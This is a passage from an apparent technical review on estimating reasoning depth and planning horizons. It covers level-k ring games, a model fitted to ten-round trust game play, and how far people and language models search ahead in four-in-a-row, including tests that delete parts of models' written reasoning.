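All four of Zhang and Sarkar's games require the researcher to assume what a level-0 player does. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, found a way to avoid this by giving people pairs of games and watching which changes they responded to. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, explain the idea with two players, each choosing a, b or c. Player 2's payoffs are:

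| Player 2 chooses | If Player 1 chooses a | If Player 1 chooses b | If Player 1 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| b | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| c | 0 | 16 | 16 |

In each of two games, Player 1 has an option that gives the highest payoff whatever Player 2 does. That option is a in the first game and c in the second. A Player 2 who expects Player 1 to be rational should choose a in the first game, for a payoff of 20, and b in the second, for a payoff of 18. Player 2's own payoffs are the same in both games, so a Player 2 who ignores Player 1's payoffs should make the same choice in both.

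Kneeland extended this to a ring of four players, in which each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. There are two versions of the game, which differ only in Player 4's payoffs, and only Player 4 has an option that is always best. Player 3 can respond correctly by expecting Player 4 to be rational. Player 2 also has to think about what Player 3 believes, and Player 1 needs one more layer of reasoning. Kneeland put each person in all four positions to see how far along the ring they reasoned.

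In Kneeland's data, 93% of people were rational and 71% also believed that others were. The figure fell to 44% with one more layer of belief, and to 22% with another. A four-player ring can't measure anything deeper. Each additional layer needs another player, so testing a model to depth 10 would take a ring of ten.

The method assumes that people ignore payoff changes too far along the ring for them to reason about. This is weaker than assuming a particular level-0 action, but it can still fail. Chen, Fong and Lin cite an experiment by Lim and Xiong in which more than three-quarters of people changed their choices between two identical ring games. Language models can also answer the same prompt differently, so a changed answer alone does not show that a model responded to a distant payoff.

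Doubt about the other player can also look like shallow reasoning. Suppose Player 2 thinks Player 1 is rational with 80% probability and follows some odd rule with 20% probability. Depending on the rule, Player 2's best choices can become a in one game and c in the other. This Player 2 has thought about Player 1's payoffs but isn't certain that Player 1 will act on them. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, used such patterns in a new experiment and found that for at least 60% of people, limited ability did not explain where they stopped reasoning about others' rationality.

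### A checklist for choosing the game

- List the best move for every level of interest and check that no two are the same. Then try other assumptions about level 0. A player who expects random choices should pick 20 in Ring 11–20, the same as level 0, whereas in the original 11–20 game that player still picks 19.
- Check how much each best move gains over the alternatives. At levels 3 and 4 of Ring 11–20, the best choice pays only one point more than choosing 20, so a slightly noisy player could easily look like level 0.
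- Use a sequence that a player can't continue from its first few steps, and change the payoffs enough to make any published answer wrong.
- Word the opponent's description in the same way at every depth.
- If the player sees an opponent's past moves, work out the best reply to the whole history before scoring the answer.
- Repeat an identical game to measure how often the player's choice changes for no reason.
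- Run the test both with and without a stated opponent level, to compare what the player can do with what it chooses to do.

### The same condition for planning horizons

To measure a planning horizon, each horizon of interest must predict a different choice somewhere in the test. A single choice between two options can divide the horizons into only two groups, so a test usually needs several. Suppose an agent chooses between 10 now and a larger amount later, and chooses without noise:

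| Agent | 20 in one step | 20 in two steps | 20 in three steps | 40 in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0 | takes 10 | takes 10 | takes 10 | takes 10 |
| P = 1 | waits | takes 10 | takes 10 | takes 10 |
| P = 2 | waits | waits | takes 10 | waits |
| P = 3 or more | waits | waits | waits | waits |
| P = 7, γ = 0.7 | waits | takes 10 | takes 10 | waits |

If the agent doesn't discount, the first three questions separate horizons of 0, 1, 2 and at least 3. The discounting agent with P = 7 gives the same three answers as the agent with P = 1, so separating them requires the fourth question. Telling P = 3 from P = 7 would require longer delays.

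Chen, Fong and Lin used a task by Bone and colleagues that separates short-sighted from far-sighted players at the first move. The player chooses up or down, chance makes a move, the player chooses again, and chance determines the payoff. A player who anticipates making the better choice the second time should start by going down, while one who treats all the final payoffs as equally likely should go up. The task shows whether someone takes their own next decision into account, but not whether they would look five decisions ahead.

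In a repeated game, the partner's behaviour determines which planning horizons the test can distinguish. In the trust game, for instance, a researcher can't tell P = 1 from P = 7 when the partner is the unforgiving investor.

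## Fitting a planning horizon to play in a repeated trust game

In the ten-round trust game, a player's choice in one round can change what the partner does in the next, so a player who looks ahead has a reason to choose differently from one who doesn't. Hula and colleagues used this difference to estimate each player's planning horizon, P, from ten choices. Their model predicts how a player with given settings, including P, would choose in any situation in the game. For each real player, they tried every combination of settings and kept the one that made the player's choices most probable. Earlier versions of the model had fixed P at 2 for everyone because longer horizons took too long to compute.

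### The settings of a player

Every player in the model has a level of reasoning k, a horizon P of 0, 2 or 7, and a guilt weight α of 0, 0.4 or 1. The guilt weight measures how much a player dislikes finishing a round with more money than the partner. If the trustee finishes a round with T units and the investor with I, the round is worth

r = T − α · max(T − I, 0)

to the trustee. The investor's formula is the same with T and I swapped. The formula simplifies one by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, which also has a term for envy, the dislike of finishing with less.

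Once both players have the same amount, each further unit the trustee keeps raises T by 1 and widens the gap by 2, so r changes by 1 − 2α. With α = 0, r rises by 1 and the trustee is purely selfish. With α = 0.4, r rises by only 0.2, so the trustee is still selfish, but weakly. With α = 1, r falls by 1, so the trustee prefers an even split. The preference switches from keeping more to splitting evenly at α = 0.5, which helps to explain why three values are enough. Hula and colleagues found that weights above 0.5 produced much the same play as 1, and weights below 0.3 much the same as 0.

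The model must include a guilt weight because many people return an even split in the tenth round, when generosity can no longer earn them anything. Without that weight, a researcher would have to attribute those returns to noise.

To keep the calculations small, the model rounds every investment to 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and every return to nothing, a sixth, a third, a half or two-thirds of the tripled sum. A reward in round τ counts towards a choice in round t only if τ − t ≤ P and τ ≤ 10. The published formula has τ + t ≤ 10 in place of τ ≤ 10. This must be a misprint, because from round 5 onwards it would exclude every future round.

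### One decision by a trustee

Suppose the investor sends 10 and keeps 10, so the trustee holds 30. The table shows what each possible return is worth to three trustees. The trustee with P = 1 expects the investor to send nothing next round if it returns nothing now, 10 if it returns 5, and 20 if it returns 10 or more. It plans to keep everything it receives then.

| Amount returned | Trustee and investor finish with | Value if selfish, P = 0 | Value if selfish, P = 1 | Value if fair-minded, P = 0 |
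|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 and 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 25 and 15 | 25 | 55 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 and 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 15 | 15 and 25 | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| 20 | 10 and 30 | 10 | 70 | 10 |

The selfish trustee with P = 0 keeps all 30. The selfish trustee that looks one round ahead returns 10, because this brings an investment of 20, worth 60 after tripling. The fair-minded trustee also returns 10, without considering the next round, because this leaves both players with 20.

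Under the softmax choice rule with β = 1/3, the far-sighted selfish trustee returns 10 about 82% of the time and the fair-minded one 69% of the time. An observer who sees a return of 10 therefore learns almost nothing about which of them is playing. This is an example of a general trade-off, in which the same behaviour can be explained by what an agent wants or by how far ahead it looks.

The far-sighted selfish trustee and the fair-minded trustee behave differently in the tenth round. Because there is no later round to plan for, the selfish trustee values its options exactly as the short-sighted one does, and it keeps all 30 about 81% of the time. The fair-minded trustee keeps everything only 2.5% of the time. Keeping everything is 33 times as probable for the selfish trustee, and returning 10 is 24 times as probable for the fair-minded one.

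A trustee with α = 0.4 is harder to classify. In the last round, it keeps everything 43% of the time, and 22% of the time it returns 10.

The test also depends on what the investor sends. After an investment of 5, the trustee holds 15 and the investor has kept 15, so the even split is to return nothing, and selfish and fair-minded trustees both do so. After an investment of 0, the trustee has no choice. In the simulations, far-sighted investors who reasoned at level 2 tended to cut their offers towards the end in case the trustee defected, so the otherwise most informative round can involve too little money for the test to work.

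### Beliefs about the partner

In the example, the trustee's expectation of what the investor would do was given, but the model has to compute it. A player at level k assumes that its partner is at level k − 1 and has the same horizon. The chain ends with a level −1 player, which considers only the current round and learns nothing about its partner.

Players don't know their partner's guilt weight, so they learn about it from the partner's choices. Each player starts with a count of 1 for each of the three weights, which gives every weight a probability of one-third. After every choice by the partner, the player adds to each count the probability that a partner with that weight would have made that choice.

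Suppose a level-0 investor sends 10 and gets 10 back. A level −1 trustee would return that much with probability 0.03 if selfish, 0.22 if its weight is 0.4, and 0.69 if fair-minded. Adding these probabilities to the investor's counts gives 1.03, 1.22 and 1.69, which raises its belief that the trustee is fair-minded from 33% to 43%. An exact calculation by Bayes' rule would raise it to 74%. After nine such returns, the model's investor reaches 63%. Because beliefs move this slowly, a single poor return rarely ends cooperation, but a trustee also needs several generous rounds to build a reputation.

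### Searching the possible futures

To value an option, the model has to average over everything that could follow within the horizon. One round has 21 possible outcomes: four investments with five returns each, plus an investment of 0. A player with P = 2 considers three rounds, which can unfold in 9,261 ways. A player with P = 7 considers eight rounds, which can unfold in about 38 billion ways, and also has to work out how the partner would reason in each case.

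Hula and colleagues therefore sampled the futures with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs also use to play board games. Each run of the search works as follows:

1. The program draws a guilt weight for the partner from the player's current beliefs and treats it as true for this run.
2. It plays the game forward. In situations it has visited before, it favours actions with high estimated values, but it adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. The bonus is c·√(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the situation, n is the number of times it has tried the action, and c is 25.
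3. When it reaches a new situation, it plays the remaining rounds up to the horizon with a simple rule based on level −1 play.
4. It adds up the rewards and averages them into the estimated value of each action it took along the way.

After 25,000 runs, the probabilities for a player's opening move were within about 0.1 of those from a million runs, and the calculation took less than two minutes. An error of 0.1 matters when the true probability is 0.2, so distinguishing between two horizons that fit almost equally well takes more runs.

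The program uses these values to compute the likelihood of the player's ten choices under each combination of k, α and P, given what happened in the rounds before each choice. This method doesn't give a margin of error for the best-fitting combination, so a careful researcher would also report how much worse the fit is for the best combination at each other horizon.

### Horizons and levels that leave no trace

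We can't infer a level-0 trustee's horizon from its choices, however many we observe. It believes that the investor is at level −1 and learns nothing, so if it looks ahead, it expects the same future income whatever it returns now. Suppose a selfish trustee holding 30 expects to earn another 30 next round in any case. Its five options are worth 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40 if it plans one round ahead, and 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 if it doesn't. The gaps between the options are the same, and the softmax rule depends only on the gaps, so the choice probabilities are the same too.

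Hula and colleagues set the planning horizon of all level-0 trustees to 0 by convention. An estimated horizon of 0 can therefore mean that a trustee doesn't look ahead, or that it looks ahead but doesn't believe its partner will react.

The same argument makes some levels of reasoning indistinguishable. A level-0 trustee behaves just like a level −1 trustee. A level-1 investor expects a level-0 trustee and a level-0 investor expects a level −1 trustee, so the two investors make the same predictions and play alike. A level-2 trustee therefore plays like a level-1 trustee, and the pattern continues at higher levels. Only levels 0, 2, 4 and so on are distinct for investors, and only levels 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on for trustees. An earlier version of the model treated all the levels as distinct and classified almost all of its simulated level-1 trustees with low guilt as level 2.

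The horizon values are also coarse. In a ten-round game, P = 2 represents horizons from 1 to 3. P = 7 produces nearly the same play as any horizon from 4 to 9, so an estimate of 7 means a horizon of at least 4.

### Coaxing followed by exploitation

The clearest sign of a long horizon is a trustee that is generous early and greedy late. A trustee is said to coax when it returns more than is needed to equalise the two players' payoffs, such as 15 out of 30 after an investment of 10. In the simulations, level-1 trustees with α = 0.4 and P = 7 coaxed fair-minded investors into sending large amounts and then began to keep the money. Level-0 investors believed the trustee was fair until almost the end, while level-2 investors became suspicious and cut their offers soon after the trustee turned greedy.

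Trustees with P = 2 tried the same thing but turned greedy too early, so they had built up less trust to exploit. A long horizon could make up for shallower reasoning about the partner. When a level-1 trustee with P = 7 met a level-2 investor with P = 2, the trustee exploited the investor for nearly the whole game.

To identify a long-sighted exploiter, an observer needs to see a trustee first coax the investor and then turn greedy. Fair-minded level-1 trustees also coaxed reluctant investors, but didn't exploit them afterwards. Late greed isn't enough by itself either, since a short-sighted selfish trustee is greedy throughout the game.

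The pattern is easiest to see at the middle guilt weight, α = 0.4. After an investment of 20, a trustee with this weight values keeping all 60 at 36 and an even split at 30. It gives up only 6 by sharing, and the prospect of further investments easily outweighs that loss. A purely selfish trustee would give up 30 by sharing. In the simulations, these trustees took so much that cooperation usually broke down and did not recover.

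### Recovering the settings of simulated players

Hula and colleagues tested the method by simulating 2,025 games, 15 for each of 135 pairings of player types, and fitting the model to the results. The fit recovered guilt weights very reliably but tended to slightly overestimate trustees' levels of reasoning.

The largest error was underestimating the investor's horizon. When an investor with P = 7 played an impulsive trustee (P = 2), the fit often gave the investor a horizon of 2. A far-sighted investor earns more by building a relationship over many rounds, but an impulsive trustee spoils the relationship early. Planning further ahead then gains the investor nothing, so far-sighted and short-sighted investors make similar choices. The fit didn't have this problem with trustees, because they mostly react to what the investor has just sent.

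An observer who wants to measure an investor's horizon should therefore pair the investor with a patient trustee. Hula and colleagues point out that planning takes effort for real people, so someone who notices that their partner is erratic may stop planning ahead. An estimate of 2 would then be correct for that game, even though the same person would plan further with a less erratic partner. Having each investor play both a patient and an impulsive trustee would show how much the estimate depends on the partner, but not whether the investor's planning changed or only its usefulness did.

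### What the fit found in people

Hula and colleagues then fitted the model to existing records of 195 pairs. All the investors were healthy. The trustees were 48 healthy strangers, 52 healthy people who had met the investor briefly, 55 people with borderline personality disorder (a condition that often involves unstable relationships), and 38 healthy people whose lower socio-economic status matched that of the patients. These groups add up to 193, and the paper doesn't account for the other two pairs.

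The average score was 11.7 for both investors and trustees, compared with 16.1 for random play. A score of 11.7 is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 31%, compared with 20% by chance. This is a modest success, but it improves on an earlier model, whose score of 15.6 for trustees was not significantly better than chance.

Investors who faced patients or trustees of lower socio-economic status had significantly shorter fitted horizons than those who faced healthy strangers. Investors who had met their partner reasoned at lower levels than those facing strangers, but their horizons did not differ significantly.

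Hula and colleagues interpret P as "consistency of play", the ability to carry one strategy through the whole game, and suggest that disruptive trustees reduced it. But their simulations show that investors whose horizons never change would produce a similar result if some faced impulsive partners. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a fitted horizon describes an investor's play with a particular partner rather than a fixed trait of the investor.

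### Adding risk aversion and irritation

*A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) identified two failures of the 2015 model. Investors simulated with the model sent patients about 30% more than the real investors had. The model also rarely reproduced sudden breakdowns in cooperation. In one game, the real investor twice cut the investment to 0 after a poor return, but the simulated investor did so in only 11% and 13.5% of runs.

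The new model multiplies the money an investor keeps by a risk-aversion factor between 0.4 and 1.8. At 1.4, a unit is worth sending only if it brings back at least 1.4. Players can also become irritated when their partner does worse than they expected. An irritated player acts with P = 0 and α = 0, and recovers if the partner then does better than expected. The researchers fitted the noise parameter β to each player instead of fixing it, and limited the planning horizon P to between 1 and 4, since 4 reproduced everything they had seen at 7.

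These changes affect estimates of the horizon because they offer other explanations for the same choices. In the 2015 model, an investor who sent little or suddenly stopped sending could only be selfish, short-sighted, suspicious or noisy. In the new model, the investor could also be cautious or annoyed. The fitted P now applies only while the player is calm, so a player no longer has a single horizon for the whole game.

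The full model improved the investors' average score from 12.96 to 8.4 and the trustees' from 11.37 to 7.6. But it uses seven parameters to explain ten choices, which Hula and colleagues call an "uncomfortable characteristic". They checked for overfitting with a score that penalises extra parameters, and the full model still scored better. However, their penalty, a version for small samples, adds only about 0.46 per parameter, while the more common version adds about 2.3. With the common penalty, the investors' scores are almost equal, at 32.8 for the three-parameter model and 32.9 for the full one, and the trustees' score worsens from 29.6 to 31.3.

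The difference in investors' horizons was no longer significant in the new model, but the comparison had also changed, so the new result is little evidence for or against the original one. In 2015, the significant difference was between investors who faced patients and investors who faced healthy strangers. The 2018 data set contained only the patients and the healthy trustees of similar socio-economic status, and investors facing either of these groups had short horizons in 2015.

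The supplement to the paper's preprint, *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017), reports how well the new model recovers its own settings. An estimate of the planning horizon counts as a success if it matches the true horizon or an adjacent one. With only four possible horizons, random guessing would succeed 62.5% of the time on average, so success by this standard is weaker evidence of accurate recovery than it seems.

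The supplement also describes play between two fully fair or two fully greedy partners as "essentially unrelated to depth of planning". But in the 2015 simulations, fair pairs earned significantly more with P = 7 than with P = 2. If the supplement is right, the trust game can measure the planning horizon only of players between the two extremes.

### Early education, age and the fitted horizon

Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018), in *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, used the seven-parameter model to study adults from a well-known experiment of the 1970s. The experiment had randomly assigned infants from low-income families to basic support, either alone or with five years of intensive education. Some 40 years later, 42 people from the education group and 36 from the control group played ten rounds as investors, as did 252 adults from Roanoke, Virginia,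 who had not been in the experiment. A computer played the trustee, choosing its replies from records of real players.

The average fitted horizon was 2.45 in the education group, 2.08 in the control group and 2.01 in the Roanoke group. Luo and colleagues conclude that people who received the early education planned further into the future. But the education group differed significantly only from the Roanoke group, which had grown up elsewhere and was more racially diverse. Only the education and control groups were randomly assigned, and the difference between them had a p-value of 0.27, which is at most weak evidence that education lengthened the horizon.

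*Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange* (Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, gives more reason for caution. It fitted the model to 784 people aged 14 to 25, who also played against a computer. The fitted horizon, P, had no noteworthy relation to age, IQ, sex or socio-economic status, but risk aversion fell with age and IQ, and alone accounted for 49% of the variation in how much people invested. If P measured a general ability to plan, we would expect it to rise with IQ or between the ages of 14 and 25. Either it measures something narrower, or ten choices are too few to measure it well in individuals.

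### What would have to change for an AI player

No published study appears to have fitted this model to an AI agent, although language models have been playing trust games for several years. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) included a repeated version with GPT-4. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), the average amounts that simulated agents sent and returned rose steadily over seven rounds. A planning horizon can't be inferred from these averages, because fair-minded agents could produce them without looking ahead. A researcher would have to fit the model to each agent's sequence of choices, and several parts of the model would need to change.

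The three guilt weights may not cover a language model's preferences. Suppose a model always returns half of the tripled sum it receives. After an investment of 10, it returns 15, which is more than the 10 needed for an even split. The same rule returns more than an even split at every investment below 20, so the model would seem to be coaxing in all of those rounds. Because the fit has no rule-following type to choose from, it could easily attribute this generosity to a far-sighted trustee.

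Two checks would help identify a trustee that follows a rule of returning half. In the last round, the rule-follower still returns half, while a selfish planner keeps everything. After an investment of 5, the rule-follower returns 7.5, while a fair-minded trustee that ignores the future returns nothing.

A model trained to be helpful might also like giving for its own sake. The guilt formula can't represent this, because guilt disappears once the partner has as much as the player. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some people send money even when the trustee isn't allowed to return any. An evaluator could first have the model play single rounds, including some where the trustee can't return money, to find out what it values when there is no future to plan for. Holding those values fixed while fitting P to the repeated game would make the evaluator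 less likely to mistake fairness or generosity for planning ahead.

**Noise.** The experimenter controls much of a language model's randomness through the sampling temperature. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) set it to 0.05 to make the results repeatable. At that setting, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, even when its answers would be split between two options at a higher temperature. The β of 1/3 came from human data and has no special meaning here, so the evaluator should fit β over a wide range and report the temperature.

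The shape of the noise may differ too. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* found that the investing model mostly sent nothing, everything or a simple fraction such as a half or a fifth. Suppose a model often sends 10 or 20 but hardly ever 15. If the value of sending 15 lies between the values of sending 10 and 20, no β can reproduce this pattern, because softmax gives an option of intermediate value an intermediate probability.

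Odd choices can also distort the estimated horizon. In the worked example, the selfish trustee with P = 1 has only about a five in 100 million chance of returning nothing. One such choice would add 16.9 to its score, more than ten rounds of random play would, and would be almost enough to rule out the longer horizon. If the model allowed a 2% chance of a random slip in every round, the same choice would add only about 5.5.

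**The partner's horizon.** Two players in the model can have different horizons, but each assumes that the other plans as far ahead as it does. Hula and colleagues assumed this partly to save computation and partly because a player can learn little about the partner's horizon in ten rounds. An AI agent might have different expectations, especially if the prompt describes its partner. A far-sighted investor that expects an impulsive trustee would send little from the start, and a researcher using the standard model might well conclude that the investor was short-sighted or selfish. An evaluator could make the partner's assumed horizon a separate parameter, ask the agent what it expects the partner to do, or tell it exactly how the partner will behave.

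The test in the tenth round works only if the player knows the game is about to end. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) told its agents in one version that play would stop after a fixed number of rounds and that no future rewards were possible. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) used some prompts that stated the number of rounds and others that were vaguer, such as saying that "almost" a certain number remained or that the game had a 10% chance of ending. Under the vaguer prompts, a selfish planner has a reason to stay generous throughout, so the evaluator can't use the clearest way to tell it from a fair-minded player.

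A person can play the ten-round game only a few times before remembering earlier games and changing strategy. An evaluator can restart a language model as often as needed, or return it to the same point in round 6 a hundred times and count its choices. The extra data largely solves the problem of fitting seven parameters to ten choices, but it doesn't help where two planning horizons lead to the same choices. Even after a thousand games against an impulsive trustee, an investor with a planning horizon of P = 7 would look much like one with P = 2.

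A scripted partner could solve that problem as well. Suppose an evaluator tells a trustee that the investor will send 5 in each of the first six rounds, then 20 in the seventh if the trustee has returned at least 5 every time, and 5 again otherwise. Returning 5 in six rounds costs the trustee 30, and the larger investment brings in an extra 45. A selfish trustee will start returning 5 in round 1 only if it looks at least six rounds ahead. A fair-minded trustee with P = 0 will return nothing, because an investment of 5 already leaves both players with equal amounts.

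## Estimating look-ahead from moves in a board game, and checking it from inside

The trust game yields only ten choices per player, and each depends on guesses about a partner. A board game yields many more choices under fixed rules, so a researcher can estimate more directly how many moves ahead a player searched. Van Opheusden and colleagues did this for four-in-a-row, in which players place pieces on any empty square and the first to get four in a line wins.

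### From moves to a depth

To judge a position quickly without looking ahead, the player model uses a heuristic, a weighted score of patterns on the board: pairs with room to grow into four, threes that need one more piece, completed fours, and closeness to the centre. The opponent's patterns count against the player.

The model then improves these scores by searching. In the paper's illustration, Black has two candidate moves, scored at 2.3 and 1.8.

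The model searches further into A because A has the higher score, and it finds three replies for White, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White will choose the reply that is worst for Black, so the value of A falls to 0.3. B now has the higher score, so the model searches B next. The minimax rule passes scores back up the tree in this way, with each side choosing what is best for itself.

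After each round of searching, the model stops with a fixed probability. It also discards candidates that score far below the best one. To reproduce human mistakes, it overlooks some patterns at random, adds noise to its scores and occasionally plays a random move. It has ten parameters, and the researchers look for the values that make a person's moves most probable. No formula gives these probabilities, so a program repeatedly simulates the model's move in each position until it matches the person's. The fewer attempts this takes, the better the fit.

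The researchers calculate search depth, which isn't one of the ten parameters, by running the fitted model on 5,482 positions from real games and measuring how long a line of best moves it builds. The result depends mostly on the stopping probability, because a player who rarely stops builds a larger tree.

People's estimated depth was 4 to 6 plies, or P = 1 to P = 2. Over five sessions of practice, the average depth of 30 players rose by about one ply. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version, and it was greater when players had more time per move. Among 40 people who played one another, the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves left out of the fitting. On an empty board, a random guess would be right one time in 36.

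Eye movements gave some evidence besides the moves themselves. Ten players whose eyes were tracked tended to look at the squares that the fitted model searched, including some up to seven moves deep in its tree.

The rise in estimated depth with practice is more reliable than the figure of 4 to 6. The model stops searching at random, so it often continues after its decision has settled. When the researchers made it stop once its decision was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. They can't tell from moves alone which stopping threshold is right, but estimated depth rose with expertise across a range of thresholds. Fitting the model was too slow for a full parameter recovery test, so they checked instead that repeated fits gave similar estimates.

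A player's knowledge of patterns can also be mistaken for deep search. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study within a long debate over whether experts mainly recognise patterns or mainly look ahead. If an expert knows a winning pattern that the heuristic lacks, the model can reproduce the expert's move only by searching until it finds the win, so it may overestimate how far the expert looked ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues found no sign of this when they tried other sets of features, but accept that they can't rule it out. The risk is greater with a neural network, which may have learned many patterns that no researcher has listed.

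Planning depth also varies with the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's routes through the gem puzzle with those of simulated planners that looked 1 to 8 gems ahead. For each group of puzzles, the planner that fitted most often was the shallowest one that could solve those puzzles. An estimate from easy puzzles would therefore be weak evidence of how far the same people can plan.

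### Reading the tree from a model's reasoning

A person's search tree is hidden, so van Opheusden and colleagues had to infer it. Because many language models write down the moves they consider, Chen and colleagues could read the tree directly and study how the models used it. They ran a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 models, counting a model run at two effort settings as two. Every pair played four games. The developers of 13 models released only summaries of the reasoning, so Chen and colleagues analysed the 9,696 complete traces from the other 14.

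GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree. If a model wrote that it could play one square and that its opponent might answer on another, the tree had a branch two plies deep. To check this, a person converted 140 traces by hand. The two versions had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%, and most of the mismatched trees differed only slightly. GPT-5 found about as many deep moves as the person did, so the conversion doesn't explain the shallow trees reported below.

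Maximum depth averaged 1.78 plies, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. A typical trace therefore covered the model's own move and often one reply, which is less than a full exchange and corresponds to P = 0. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers controlled for this breadth, depth did not predict winning, though 14 models are too few to rule out a modest effect.

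### Which part of the tree predicts the move

To test whether models acted on the deeper moves in their traces, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for turning a tree into a choice:

- The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the branches and passes the scores back by minimax.
- The myopic rule scores each position right after the model's own move and ignores everything deeper.
- The discount rule mixes the two. A position's value is (1 − w) times its own score plus w times the value passed back from below, so w = 0 is the myopic rule and w = 1 is the full-tree rule.
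- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move.

The small tree from the illustration is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a trace covers moves A and B and White's three replies to A, but leaves out a third legal move, C, which the heuristic scores at 2.6.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | 0.3 | 1.8 | not considered | B |
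| Myopic | 2.3 | 1.8 | not considered | A |
| Discount, w = 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | not considered | A |
| Discount, w = 0.44 | 1.4 | 1.8 | not considered | B |
| No-tree | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | C |

Under the softmax choice rule with these values, a myopic player picks A over B 62% of the time and a full-tree player does so 18% of the time. A is therefore about 3.4 times as probable from a myopic player as from a full-tree player. The fit combines this kind of evidence from the model's moves over thousands of turns.

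The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models that produced enough usable trees; one other model produced too few. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the actual move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted w was close to zero for every model. The no-tree rule did worst, so the traces contained information about the choice, mainly by showing which first moves the model had considered.

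The myopic rule still accounts for some danger because its score counts the opponent's unfinished lines. A move that leaves the opponent with three in a row scores badly even without a search for the winning reply. Models that gave these threats more weight won more often.

Chen and colleagues also simulated players that followed each rule and checked whether the fit could identify the rule. It could for 12 of the 13 models, all but the one with the least data. They then replaced the heuristic with a more general one that made no assumptions about which patterns matter. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for every model, but w, which had been close to zero for all of them, was now 0.21 and 0.23 for two models and 0.44 for a third. In the example above, the preferred move switches from A to B at w = 0.25, so a weight of 0.44 can change a decision. The claim that models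 ignore deeper moves entirely is therefore too strong for at least one of them.

The comparison may also be biased against the full-tree rule. In the example, that rule lowers A's score because the trace includes replies to it, while B keeps its original score because the trace goes no further. A reply adds an opposing piece, which usually makes the position look worse. If models tend to write out replies to the moves they favour, the full-tree rule will lower the scores of those moves, and the myopic rule will fit better even if the deeper lines had some influence.

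### Deleting the deeper reasoning

Chen and colleagues' second test avoids this problem because it needs no scoring formula. They took traces from three models and had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph with the candidate move it discussed and the depth of the moves it mentioned. They then deleted some paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the same model and had it choose a move again immediately. They always deleted the paragraph announcing the final decision so the model couldn't copy it. The table shows how often each model changed its move.

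| What else they deleted | For the chosen move | For the most discussed rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| All discussion of the move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

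Deleting all the reasoning about the chosen move often changed the decision, so the written reasoning affects the choice. But deleting only the paragraphs about later moves, while keeping those about the first move, changed at most 4.5% of decisions. That was less than three percentage points more than when the same kind of paragraphs were deleted for a rejected move.

This is the best evidence in the study, but a paragraph that mentions only the first move can contain the conclusion of a deeper search. Suppose a model works through four plies and then writes that the central square looks strongest. The test deletes the four plies and keeps the conclusion, and the model plays the central square. This shows that the model doesn't need to reread the deep line, but the line may still have produced the conclusion. A more direct test would change a deep line so that it refutes the favoured move,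 then let the model write its own conclusion.

The first row of the table also shows that the models still chose the same move between 40% and 68% of the time when all discussion of it was removed. They could have found it again from the remaining text, such as an opening survey of threats, or through processing they never wrote down.

### How far the four-in-a-row result reaches

The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between rules. The human figure of 4 to 6 plies comes from a fitted model whose search is not written out and often runs longer than it needs to, whereas the figure of 1.78 counts only moves that a language model named in writing. A fair comparison would use the same method on both, either by fitting van Opheusden and colleagues' model to the language models' moves or by recording people's search directly. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic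 problems* recorded people's search in a similar game by giving them a spare board to try out moves on before committing to one. The players explored few moves and often missed the opponent's winning moves.

Experience also matters, because the people in the four-in-a-row experiments practised for hours, while the language models received the rules in a prompt. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes human newcomers as relying largely on quick, shallow simulation, so the models may be more like beginners than like a different kind of player.

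Stronger models have since overtaken all 14, and no published study appears to have repeated the deletion test on the newer models. The result also comes from a single game. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, reach a similar conclusion from a different task, where an agent answers questions by moving from fact to fact through a database. They set traps, steps that looked best at the time but led away from the answer. An agent that always took the best-looking next step often fell into a trap on its first move, and one that simulated a few steps ahead did so much less often.

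That is weaker support than it seems, because Wang, Wu and colleagues define step-by-step reasoning as a rule that takes the best-looking next step. Their experiments, mostly on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, show that following this short-sighted rule hurts performance on the task and that adding look-ahead helps. They don't show that a model reasoning freely in text would follow the rule.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

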